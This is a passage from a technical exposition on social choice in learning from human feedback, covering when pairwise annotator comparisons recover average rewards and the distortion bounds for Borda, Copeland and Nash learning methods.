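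Elections can also register intensity through turnout. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that when voting is costly and voluntary, majority rule is utilitarian in large elections. In one of its examples, the smaller side wins because its supporters vote at least nine times as often as their opponents. Paid annotators who must label every pair they receive cannot show intensity this way. Feedback that users volunteer might carry some of this information, but only if the users who respond are those with the most at stake in the answer.

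### Which conditions fit which annotators

A developer can sometimes rule out a condition from the win rates. For example, if there is a majority cycle, no single curve can apply to every pair. But passing such a check is weak evidence that the condition holds. In the previous section's example, with three types of annotator rating short, medium and long summaries, a Bradley-Terry model fit the win rates perfectly, yet the ranking didn't match the ranking by average reward. A developer therefore has to justify any of these conditions partly from knowledge of the task and the annotators.

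The Pell Grant example meets none of the conditions in the table below, because a small group with a great deal at stake skews the deviations, ties intensity to ranking and produces large gaps. "Not always" means the condition alone does not guarantee agreement.

| Condition | Majority matches average? | Borda matches average? | Most plausible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical annotators | Yes | Yes | Questions with a shared standard |
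| Linear link function | Yes | Yes | No real population exactly |
| Everyone uses the same two reward values | Yes | Yes | Pass-or-fail judgments with similar stakes |
| Deviations independent and identically distributed across responses | Yes | Yes | Slips and misreadings |
| Small scaled gaps | If averages differ by more than η²M³/12 | If averages differ by more than η²M³/12 | Nearly random choices |
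| Noise-free choices, rewards in equal steps, uniform sampling | Not always | Yes | Short lists with no extreme responses |
| As above, but equal steps only on average and intensity independent of ranking, in a large population | Not always | Approximately | Matters of taste |
| Jointly symmetric deviations, noisy choices | Yes | Not always | Traits with a bell curve of ideals, such as length |
| Noise-free choices, mean and median gaps with the same sign for every pair | Yes | Not always | Disagreements without a strongly affected minority |

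## What comparisons leave out and how to recover it

Each condition in the previous section is an assumption about the annotators. A developer who cannot defend any of these assumptions cannot, in general, recover the average rewards from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many they collect or how they process them. Unless otherwise noted, choices below follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 1.

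### One win rate, two averages

The new response from earlier raises the reward by 1 for 70% of annotators and lowers it by 4 for the other 30%. Its average gap over the old response is −0.5 and its win rate is 0.517. In a second population where everyone prefers the new response by 0.069, the win rate is the same, since $\sigma(0.069)=0.517$, but the average gap is positive.

An anonymous dataset on these two responses contains only a count of wins for each, and with enough labels the winning share approaches 0.517 in both populations. Any algorithm must therefore rank the responses the same way for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every link function except a linear one.

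A lopsided win rate can still show which response has the higher average reward if the developer knows a limit on how strongly any annotator feels. If no annotator's gap is larger than 4, a win rate of 0.517 is compatible with any average gap from −0.57 to 0.80. The average gap is lowest when a minority loses the maximum and everyone else gains a moderate amount. Solving that case for a given limit gives the win rate above which the winner must also have the higher average.

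| Largest gap of any annotator | Win rate that settles the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 74% |

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Three papers prove different versions of the claim that anonymous comparisons do not identify average rewards. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses two equally common types of people and noise-free choices. In one population, half the people gain 3 from a response and half lose 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The average gain is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second, yet the response wins exactly half its comparisons in both. This example depends on the choices being noise-free. With Bradley-Terry choices, the response would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, so the majority choice would match the sign of the average gain in both.

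Procaccia and colleagues also use two equally common types, but with Bradley-Terry choices. Their theorem concerns the size of the average rewards. If everyone prefers $b$ to $a$ by 0.69, then $b$ wins two thirds of comparisons. It also wins two thirds if half prefer $b$ by 6.9 and half prefer $a$ by 0.69, but the average gap is then 3.1. This gap grows without limit as the first group's preference for $b$ gets stronger, and a tiny adjustment to the second group's preference keeps the win rate fixed. An algorithm's estimate of the average rewards from comparisons can therefore be arbitrarily far from the truth. In both populations $b$ has the higher average, so the order is the same.

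With noisy choices, the response that wins most comparisons also has the higher average reward here, because two equally common types always disagree symmetrically. This exception is narrow, because any unequal split allows a reversal if the reward gaps are large enough. For example, if 51% of people gain 4 from a response relative to the alternative and 49% lose 5, the response wins 50.4% of comparisons although its average reward is 0.41 lower. Knowing the exact shares does not help, because a population of identical people can also be divided 51 to 49.

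Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result, which holds for as few as two types and any continuous link function, is compatible with the exception because of how they define learnable. They require a sample size that may depend on the average rewards but not on how widely individual rewards are spread around them. One of their proofs multiplies everyone's rewards by a factor $\gamma$ and adds indifferent people until the original members make up only $1/\gamma$ of the population. The averages do not change, but the labels become close to coin flips. Suppose everyone originally gains 1 from a response. With $\gamma=100$, 1% of people gain 100 and the rest do not care, so the response wins 50.5% of comparisons. A developer would need about 40,000 labels to put that win rate two standard errors above one half, and 4 million with $\gamma=1{,}000$.

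Unlimited data would give the right answer in that case, so the proof shows only that no fixed sample size is always enough. The same problem arises with two equally common annotator types. If their gaps are 6 and −4, the average is 1 and finding the right answer takes about 17,000 labels by the same standard, but it takes about 350 million if the gaps are 11 and −9, which have the same average.

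Another proof, which needs at least four types, shows that even unlimited comparison data can fail to show which response has the higher average reward. Suppose four equally common types have reward gaps of about 3.37, −0.55, −1.19 and −0.27. The average gap is about 0.34, but the win rate is exactly one half. Reversing all the signs changes the average to about −0.34 and leaves the win rate at one half. The construction extends to longer lists of responses, although the number of types it uses grows very quickly.

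The data may still contain enough information when there are few types and many responses. With two types and five responses, there are nine unknowns (four reward gaps for each type and the share of annotators who belong to the first type) and ten win rates. Having more equations than unknowns does not prove that the solution is unique, but Procaccia and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtained positive results for mixtures of ranking models with sufficiently many alternatives. A developer relying on this would need to know the number of types.

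### Assuming symmetry: the sign estimator

Under joint symmetry, anonymous comparisons are enough to find the ranking by average reward, provided that the method follows majorities. Ordinary reward learning does not. Aouad and colleagues replace its loss with one that depends only on which response the model scores higher:

$$L_{\text{sign}}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,s\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big],$$

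where $s$ is 1 if the annotator picks $y$ and −1 if the annotator picks $y'$. This is the 0-1 loss of binary classification, up to a constant and a scaling factor. Every label that contradicts the model's order costs the same amount, whether the model scores the two responses nearly equal or far apart.

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the model sides with the majority. Under joint symmetry, the average reward $\bar r$ does so on every pair, so it minimises the loss. Any other reward function has an excess loss of

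$$L_{\text{sign}}(r)-L_{\text{sign}}(\bar r)=2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|2P(y\succ y')-1\big|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r\text{ and }\bar r\text{ order the pair differently}\}\Big].$$

This is zero only if the two functions agree on essentially every pair in the data, setting aside pairs with equal averages.

In the earlier example, where two equal groups have the reward vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ over accuracy and length, ordinary training wrongly rewarded length. If two responses differ by $x_1$ in accuracy and $x_2$ in length, the first one's win rate is

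$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(2x_1-x_2)+\sigma(x_2)\big],$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $x_1>0$. The sign estimator therefore recovers the average direction, $(1,0)$, which ignores length.

The method needs no information about annotators, and a developer can adopt it by replacing the loss function in an existing pipeline. However, it needs more data. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the angle takes eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The proof requires comparisons that cover every direction in feature space, including many between nearly identical responses.

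A rough calculation explains the cube root. Turning the vector by a small angle $\theta$ reverses the order of a share of pairs proportional to $\theta$. The average gap in those pairs is also proportional to $\theta$, so the expected loss rises only by about $\theta^2$. The random error in comparing the two losses is about $\sqrt{\theta/n}$. The turn becomes detectable once $\theta^2$ exceeds that error, which happens at about $\theta=n^{-1/3}$. This rate is still far better than that of earlier methods that allow comparably general populations. Aouad and colleagues report that the best of these have errors that shrink as $n^{-1/d}$ with $d$ features, so halving the error takes about $2^d$ times the data.

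Computation is harder too. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow, and minimising it exactly is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore use the approximation

$$\operatorname{sign}(t)\approx 2\sigma(\tau t)-1$$

and adjust the steepness $\tau$ during training. The steepness matters for more than speed. When $\tau$ is small, the approximation is nearly a straight line, and the loss for a reward vector of fixed length depends mainly on average win margins. If the features are normally distributed, uncorrelated and of equal variance, the best vector then has the same direction as the biased Bradley-Terry fit. A convex loss such as the logistic or hinge loss would be easier to minimise, but Aouad and colleagues warn that it would essentially bring back the ordinary estimator.

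If symmetry fails, the sign estimator still favors the majority's choice. In the 70/30 population it chooses the new response, and in the Pell Grant case it leaves out the grant information, just as ordinary training does. When it can score every response freely, it is equivalent to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. It also recovers only the order of the responses, since any increasing transformation of the rewards has the same loss. Unless rewards are linear, adjusting the penalty for departing from the reference policy cannot fix this, because the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards are also undetermined.

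### Linking two labels to one annotator

A developer unwilling to assume symmetry must collect more than anonymous comparisons. The least demanding addition is to record that two labels came from the same person, without recording who that person is.

Suppose each annotator compares the same two responses twice and decides afresh each time. In the 70/30 population, an annotator picks the new response both times with probability

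$$0.7\,\sigma(1)^2+0.3\,\sigma(-4)^2=0.374.$$

In the population where everyone has a gap of 0.069, the probability is $0.517^2=0.267$. Linked labels therefore make it possible to distinguish two populations that were indistinguishable with anonymous labels.

Two labels from each annotator do not distinguish all populations. If half the annotators gain 1.69 and half lose 1.45, the response has a win rate of 0.517 and wins both times with probability 0.374. Both figures are the same as in the 70/30 population, but the average gap is +0.12 instead of −0.5. A third label from each annotator would distinguish the two populations, since the probability of three wins is 0.27 in the 70/30 population and 0.30 in the other.

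Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO. Let $g$ be a randomly drawn annotator's reward gap on a pair, with mean $\bar g$ and variance $v$. DPO treats the win rate as $\sigma(\bar g)$. Expanding $\sigma(g)$ around $\bar g$ and averaging over annotators gives a better approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]\approx\sigma(\bar g)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,v.$$

The first-order term of the Taylor expansion drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. When annotators differ, the second-order term moves the predicted win rate towards one half, because $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to the mean gap.

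To estimate $v$, let $J_1$ be the probability that an annotator who sees the pair twice picks $y$ both times, and let $J_2$ be the probability of picking $y$ first and $y'$ second. Then

$$J_1=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)^2],\qquad J_1+J_2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)],$$

so $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of annotators' choice probabilities. A small change in $g$ changes $\sigma(g)$ by about $\sigma'(\bar g)$ times as much, which leads to

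$$v\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar g)^2}.$$

Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice. Instead, a separate model is trained to predict the joint outcome of two different comparisons by the same person, and is then applied to a repeated pair. If the data contain no repeated pairs, its accuracy on them depends on extrapolation. During training, the gap implied by the policy replaces $\bar g$, and a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the correction. The theory suggests $\alpha=1$, while ordinary DPO has $\alpha=0$. The same paper proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels can estimate $v$ consistently, so this approach requires data that link each person's labels.

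We can check the correction on single pairs by finding the gap at which the predicted win rate matches the true win rate. Several gaps may match because the corrected curve bends back at large gaps. The table lists the matching gap nearest zero.

| Population | Win rate | True average gap | DPO's gap | Corrected gap (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half gain 2, half lose 1 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
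| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 4 | 0.517 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In the symmetric population, the correction removes nearly all of the error. In the skewed one, it moves the estimate further from the truth. Rewriting the corrected win rate shows why:

$$P-\tfrac12\approx\big(\sigma(\bar g)-\tfrac12\big)\big(1-\alpha\,v\,\sigma'(\bar g)\big).$$

As long as the last factor is positive, the sign of the gap matches the majority preference. The correction enlarges gaps that disagreement has shrunk, which can repair a Borda ranking when annotators differ more about some pairs than others. But variance is unsigned, so it can't be used to detect that the losers lose far more than the winners gain. A larger $\alpha$ can make the last factor negative and reverse the order, which happens in the 70/30 case when $\alpha$ is above about 2.3. The same $\alpha$ would also reverse a narrow but correct majority in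 a symmetric population whose choice probabilities vary as much.

Other methods use linked labels to estimate the full distribution of types. Halpern and colleagues describe results for linear rewards in which two comparisons per annotator identify this distribution, under what they call mild structural conditions. The annotator need not repeat a question, because different pairs carry information about the same reward vectors. Some of these results assume noise-free choices, which reveal only the direction of each person's vector, so the developer would have to assume its length to compute an average.

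### A label from every type

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can learn the policy that is best for average reward if a developer knows the annotator types, has one annotator of each type label every pair, and trains only on the pairs where all the types agree.

Let there be $K$ equally common types with gaps $g_1,\dots,g_K$ on some pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that type $k$ picks the first response are $e^{g_k}$. The types choose independently, so the odds of a unanimous choice for the first response against a unanimous choice for the second are the product of these, $e^{g_1+\dots+g_K}$. Therefore

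$$P(\text{all pick } y\mid\text{all agree})=\sigma(g_1+\dots+g_K)=\sigma(K\bar g).$$

Among unanimous panels, the win rate depends only on the average gap. The consensus loss is therefore the DPO loss with the policy's implied gap multiplied by $K$ when the panel is unanimous, and zero when it disagrees.

In the earlier example with three summaries, the medium summary beats the short one in 50.3% of ordinary comparisons, although its average reward is a third of a point lower. The medium summary's reward minus the short one's is 1, −3 and 1 for the three annotator types, which sums to −1. The medium summary therefore wins only $\sigma(-1)=27\%$ of unanimous panels, so the consensus loss correctly ranks the short summary higher.

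About 9% of panels are unanimous on that pair, so the developer discards roughly ten panels for each usable one. The discarded share grows with the number of types. To represent the 70/30 population with equally common types, a panel needs ten members, seven who gain 1 and three who lose 4. Only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous, so the developer would get about one usable observation for every 100,000 labels.

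Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three annotator types and Bradley-Terry choices, any loss that recovers the best policy for every population must ignore disagreements, so a better loss cannot save the discarded panels. The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair of responses only through the policy and the reference policy.

The proof is based on how each pattern of labels would push the policy's implied gap. At the true average gap, the pushes from all the patterns, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel. Suppose a population has four types of annotator, where one is almost certain to pick $y$, another is almost certain to pick $y'$, and the other two are undecided. If the first two types' gaps offset each other, the undecided types alone determine the average gap. Nearly every panel then disagrees, in one of four patterns. The undecided types' choice probabilities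 can vary in many ways without changing the average gap, and the pushes stay the same because they depend only on the pattern and that average. They must still cancel in every case, which is possible only if they are all zero.

The consensus loss is also sensitive to the form of the noise. When types want different things, a panel can agree only if somebody chooses against their own preference. The method estimates how strongly people feel from how rarely they do this, so careless mistakes make their preferences look weaker. If annotators in the summary example accidentally gave the opposite label 5% of the time, the medium summary would win 38% of unanimous panels instead of 27%, and the inferred gap would be half its true size. If choices had no noise, no panel would agree on a disputed pair, so the loss would have no data on it.

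### A reward model for each type

The theorem about disagreements does not apply if the developer first trains reward models and then combines them. For each type, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to that type's comparisons alone. Since members of a type share one reward function, each fit recovers its type's rewards up to an added constant. The average reward is then

$$\hat r(y)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat r_k(y).$$

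The added constants do not affect the ranking. Annotators do not have to label the same pairs, and every label is used. The weights can also come from the population the model will serve instead of the annotator pool. In the Pell Grant case, a company whose customers are mostly rich could weight low-income students by their share of all applicants.

Shirali and colleagues recommend this as the practical solution. They suggest relabelling a set of comparisons using the average, then running DPO on the new labels, which avoids reinforcement learning. If the response with the higher average always wins, the labels give the correct ranking but lose the sizes of the gaps. Drawing each label with probability $\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))$ preserves both. In the 70/30 case, the new response would then win 38% of the relabelled comparisons, down from 52% of the originals.

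The developer must train and store an additional reward model for each type, and needs enough comparisons from small groups to fit theirs. People within each type must also have similar needs. If a group labelled "low-income students" contains people with very different needs, its reward model will combine their preferences with the same distortions as before.

The Bradley-Terry fit returns each type's rewards multiplied by its choice sharpness, so it cannot distinguish people who care more from people who label more carefully. Suppose half the population gains 1 from a response and the other half loses 1.5. If the first group's sharpness is 3 and the second's is 1, the fitted gaps are 3 and −1.5. The response then appears better on average, with a fitted gap of 0.75, although the true average gap is −0.25. The consensus loss and linked labels have the same ambiguity because they also infer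 intensity from noise.

If annotators' types weren't recorded, a developer can try to infer them from which labels came from the same annotator. Aouad and colleagues describe an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that starts with a chosen number of segments. It assigns each annotator to a segment, fits a reward model to each segment's comparisons, and repeats both steps with the new models. With one segment, this is ordinary reward learning, and with as many segments as annotators, it produces a model for each person.

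This procedure cannot work with only one label per person on a single pair. It could place everyone who picked the new response in one segment and everyone else in another. Both groups would then be unanimous, and their fitted gaps would grow without limit. More labels per annotator make the assignment more reliable, but the developer still has to choose the number of segments, and each additional segment leaves less data for the others. Aouad and colleagues add that the algorithm may settle on a spurious solution. Shirali and colleagues similarly object that EM-DPO, which learns the types and a policy for each type together, lacks guarantees and needs further assumptions to identify the types.

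### Asking for more than a choice

A developer can change the question instead of learning more about who gave each label. One small change is to show three responses and ask for the best. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that, under suitable structural conditions, best-of-three choices make a population's preferences almost completely identifiable.

A simple case shows how a third option helps. Add another response that everyone values exactly as much as the old one, and suppose that annotators pick each option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry. Someone with a gap of $g$ then picks the new response with probability

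$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+2}=\sigma(g-\ln 2).$$

The third option shifts every annotator to a different point on the logistic curve. The new response gets 41% of the choices in the 70/30 population and 35% in the population where everyone has a gap of 0.069. These populations looked identical in pairwise comparisons, but the third option makes them distinguishable even when the labels are anonymous.

The calculation relies on annotators treating the three options as unrelated. If the added response is a paraphrase of the old one, annotators may first choose between the old and new responses, and only then between the two versions of the old one. The new response would then keep its 52% share in both populations, so adding the third option would not help tell them apart. Reading three responses also takes longer than reading two.

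Labelling software can record response times automatically. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes can indicate how strong a preference is, which the label does not record. People often decide quickly when one option is much better for them and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. But they also take longer when the answers are long, the prompt is difficult or they are interrupted, so a developer would have to account for these causes before treating a quick decision as a strong preference. The developer would also have to calibrate separately for annotators who work at different speeds.

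The most direct approach is to ask people for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on each person's rewards recovers the average exactly. For a response $y$, the regression chooses the number $\hat r(y)$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(\hat r(y)-r_k(y))^2\big],$$

and the minimiser of an expected squared difference is the mean. The types can remain hidden and the ratings anonymous. In the 70/30 population, individual gaps have a standard deviation of 2.3. If each person rated both responses accurately, about 84 people would be enough to put the average gap of −0.5 two standard errors below zero, whereas no number of anonymous comparisons would reveal its sign.

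Accurate ratings are hard to get. The regression averages whatever numbers people write down, but one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9. A rating scale can also compress strong preferences, much as win rates do. If the people who really lose 4 can record a loss of only 2, the average gap becomes 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the new response wins again. Annotators may also exaggerate on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule already gives them a reason to misreport their preferences, but a single comparison at least limits how much one person can exaggerate. With ratings, if the 70% who gain 1 report a gain of 2, the average gap moves from −0.5 to 0.2.

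## How much average reward can be lost

Anonymous comparisons cannot in general identify the response with the highest average reward, but they may still be enough to avoid a very bad one. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this for elections in 2006, called distortion, and Gölz and colleagues adapted it to language models. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $\eta$. Write $\bar r(\pi)$ for the average reward of the responses that a policy $\pi$ produces. A method's distortion is then

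$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}\bar r(\pi)}{\bar r(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

where the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy. With a distortion of 4, there are populations for which it achieves only about a quarter of the possible average.

No reward gap can exceed 1, so $\eta$ is also the largest scaled gap an annotator can have. Most of the examples below use $\eta=5$, where an annotator with that gap picks the better response 99.3% of the time.

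Research on elections usually assumes noise-free rankings. As Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) explain in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion unless we restrict the voters' utilities. Without such a restriction, the best randomised rule for many voters ignores the ballots and picks a candidate at random. If each voter's utilities must add up to 1, the lowest possible distortion still grows with the square of the number of candidates for deterministic rules and with its square root for randomised ones. These bounds are of little use for language models, which can produce an enormous number of responses.

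Better bounds are possible when annotators choose noisily, because win rates then partly reflect how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. For several methods, the worst-case loss then depends on $\eta$ instead of the number of responses.

### Two straight lines around the logistic curve

If the link function were a straight line, win rates would determine average reward gaps exactly. Gölz and colleagues use the fact that the logistic curve lies between two straight lines. For gaps $t$ between 0 and 1, $\sigma(\eta t)$ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\eta/4$, and above the chord joining its values at 0 and 1, which has slope $s=\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12$. For negative gaps, the lines swap places. At $\eta=5$, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.49.

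Suppose an annotator gives two responses the rewards $u$ and $v$. Then

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u-s\,v.$$

When $u\ge v$, the tangent gives an upper bound of $\tfrac{\eta}{4}(u-v)$, and replacing the slope in front of $v$ with the smaller $s$ can only raise it. When $u<v$, the chord gives $s(u-v)$, and replacing the slope in front of $u$ with the larger $\eta/4$ can only raise that. The right side is linear in the rewards, so averaging over annotators gives

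$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar r(y)-s\,\bar r(y').$$

If $y$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y'$, the left side is at least zero, and therefore

$$\bar r(y')\le\kappa(\eta)\,\bar r(y),\qquad \kappa(\eta)=\frac{\eta/4}{s}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is about 1.08 at sharpness $\eta=1$ and 2.53 at $\eta=5$, and it approaches $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. At $\eta=5$, a response that wins a majority against a rival must have at least 39% of that rival's average reward.

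### A loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa(\eta)$ when there are many responses. Their proof uses a population that splits over one response. A minority gives that response a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The majority gives it 0 and every other response a small reward $h$.

The size of the minority is set so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons. With $\eta=5$ and $h=0.1$, the minority makes up 19.9% of the population, and the special response's win rate against any other is

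$$0.199\times 0.993+0.801\times 0.378=0.5.$$

Everyone is indifferent between any two of the other responses, so each wins half of those comparisons too. But the special response has an average reward of 0.199, while each of the others has 0.080. The ratio is 2.48 and approaches 2.53 as $h$ shrinks.

The labels look the same whichever response is special, so a rule can only guess. With 100 responses, a random guess achieves an average reward of 0.081, while the best is 2.45 times as high. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the proof to methods that choose each pair based on earlier answers. These methods do no better, because each answer is still equally likely to favor either response.

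A rule with several labels from each annotator could detect the minority here, because minority members repeatedly pick the special response. Gölz and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the bound for linked labels, in which the special response loses narrowly to each of the others. This version applies to any rule that assigns a probability of at most $1/m$ to a response that loses every head-to-head contest, where $m$ is the number of responses. Borda and many other standard rules meet this condition. To beat the bound, a rule would have to favour a response that a majority rejects in every comparison.

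### Borda and Copeland

Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, $\hat y$. Gölz and colleagues bound its loss by using the inequality twice. The average Borda score over the comparison distribution $D$ is one half, so the winner's score is at least that. By the inequality, the average reward of a response drawn from $D$, written $\bar r(D)$, is at most $\kappa\,\bar r(\hat y)$. The winner's Borda score is also at least as high as that of the best response $y^*$, which gives

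$$\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar r(\hat y)+\big(\tfrac{\eta}{4}-s\big)\,\bar r(D)\;\ge\;s\,\bar r(y^*).$$

Substituting the first result into the second gives $\bar r(y^*)\le\kappa^2\,\bar r(\hat y)$. The factor $\kappa^2$ grows with the square of $\eta$ and equals 6.4 at $\eta=5$.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved it to

$$\eta\,\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}=2\kappa(\eta),$$

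or 5.07 at $\eta=5$. Their proof uses the curvature of the logistic function, which bends downward for positive gaps and upward for negative ones, instead of straight lines alone. They assume that all responses count equally in the Borda score. However, the bound does not depend on the number of responses, so we can treat a common response as many copies of a single one and apply it to other comparison distributions.

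Alipour and Goyal prove the same bound for Copeland. A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model therefore gets the same guarantee as one who pools the labels.

The new bound improves on $\kappa^2$ only when $\eta$ is above about 3.8. The $\kappa^2$ bound also holds for Copeland, because if a Copeland winner loses to some response, it beats or ties a third response that beats or ties the one it lost to, and each of these two steps contributes at most a factor of $\kappa$. The table shows the smaller of the two bounds.

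| Choice sharpness η | Unavoidable loss, κ | Upper bound for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

For large $\eta$, the upper bounds are nearly exact. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's distortion is at least about $\eta$, and Alipour and Goyal show the same for Copeland, so both can lose about twice as much as necessary. In the following population, Borda exceeds the unavoidable loss at $\eta=5$.

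| Annotator type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (15%) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 2 (13%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 3 (72%) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.220 | 0.072 | 0.150 |

Let $c$ make up 90% of the comparison distribution, and $a$ and $b$ 5% each. Response $a$ has the highest average reward and beats $b$ in 54.4% of comparisons and $c$ in 50.7%. But $b$ beats $c$ in 51.4%, and comparisons with $c$ dominate the Borda scores, which are 0.511 for $b$, 0.509 for $a$ and 0.499 for $c$. RLHF would choose $b$ and lose a factor of 3.1 in average reward. Type 1's reward of 0.6 for $a$ has little effect because it raises $a$'s win rate against $c$ within type 1 only from 1% to 12%. Type 3 is a much larger group, and its reward of 0.1 for $b$ raises $b$'s win rate against $c$ within the group from 50% to 62%.

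Rules that consider only first choices can do far worse. Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion is at least about $e^\eta/2$ or $m/2$, whichever is smaller. At $\eta=5$ with 150 or more responses, plurality can lose a factor of more than 70, because similar responses split the vote. The distortion from choosing a random annotator's favourite grows in proportion to the number of responses.

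### Nash learning from human feedback

Gölz and colleagues show that one existing method achieves the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not give responses scores. It looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The Nash policy $\pi_N$ satisfies

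$$P(\pi_N\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

We can see why such a policy exists by considering a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the annotator prefers wins. The game is symmetric, and one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a strategy that at least breaks even against any opponent if players may randomise.

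Voting theorists call the resulting distribution a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). If one response beats all the others, the lottery puts all its probability on that response. In the circular example from the first section, it gives each response a probability of one third.

The proof of its guarantee takes one step. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest average reward. Since $\pi_N$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $\pi^*$, averaging the earlier inequality over the responses of both policies gives

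$$0\;\le\;P(\pi_N\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar r(\pi_N)-s\,\bar r(\pi^*),$$

and therefore $\bar r(\pi^*)\le\kappa(\eta)\,\bar r(\pi_N)$. This matches the lower bound exactly. The Borda proof needed two steps because the Borda score compares the winner with responses drawn from $D$, whereas the Nash policy must hold its own against the best policy directly. In the three-type population above, Nash learning would choose $a$ and lose nothing.

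This result requires randomisation. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about $\tfrac58\eta$ for large $\eta$, compared with $\tfrac12\eta$ for Nash learning.

The guarantee also does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate its win rate. RLHF's guarantee does depend on these frequencies, and its loss is unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. They leave open whether maximal lotteries or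 Copeland would produce a better leaderboard.

Developers approximate the Nash policy by self-play, training a policy against opponents generated from its own successive versions. This requires a model that predicts win rates for pairs of responses. Exact copies of a response do not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

Nash learning does not recover how strongly people feel. With only two responses, it picks the one the majority prefers. In the Pell Grant case, mentioning the grant gives a reward of 6 to 20% of customers, and leaving it out gives a reward of 1 to the other 80%. Nash learning therefore leaves it out, which gives an average reward of 0.8 instead of 1.2, lower by a factor of 1.5.

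### The effect of the reference policy

Developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For fairness, Gölz and colleagues therefore compare the trained policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference, as measured by KL divergence. They show that the penalty is equivalent to a fixed limit on distance, since the trained policy also maximises the fitted reward among all policies no further from the reference than it is. Under this limit, the sizes of the fitted rewards matter as well as their order.

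For Nash learning, both players must stay within the budget. The best policy within the budget is then among the policies that the Nash policy must match, so the proof still works and the distortion is still at most $\kappa(\eta)$ for any reference policy and any penalty strength. The proof requires only that the set of allowed policies be closed and include every mixture of its members, so it also covers other ways of measuring distance.

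For RLHF, the penalty can make the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues give a three-response example, shown here with numbers for $\eta=5$.

| Annotator type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

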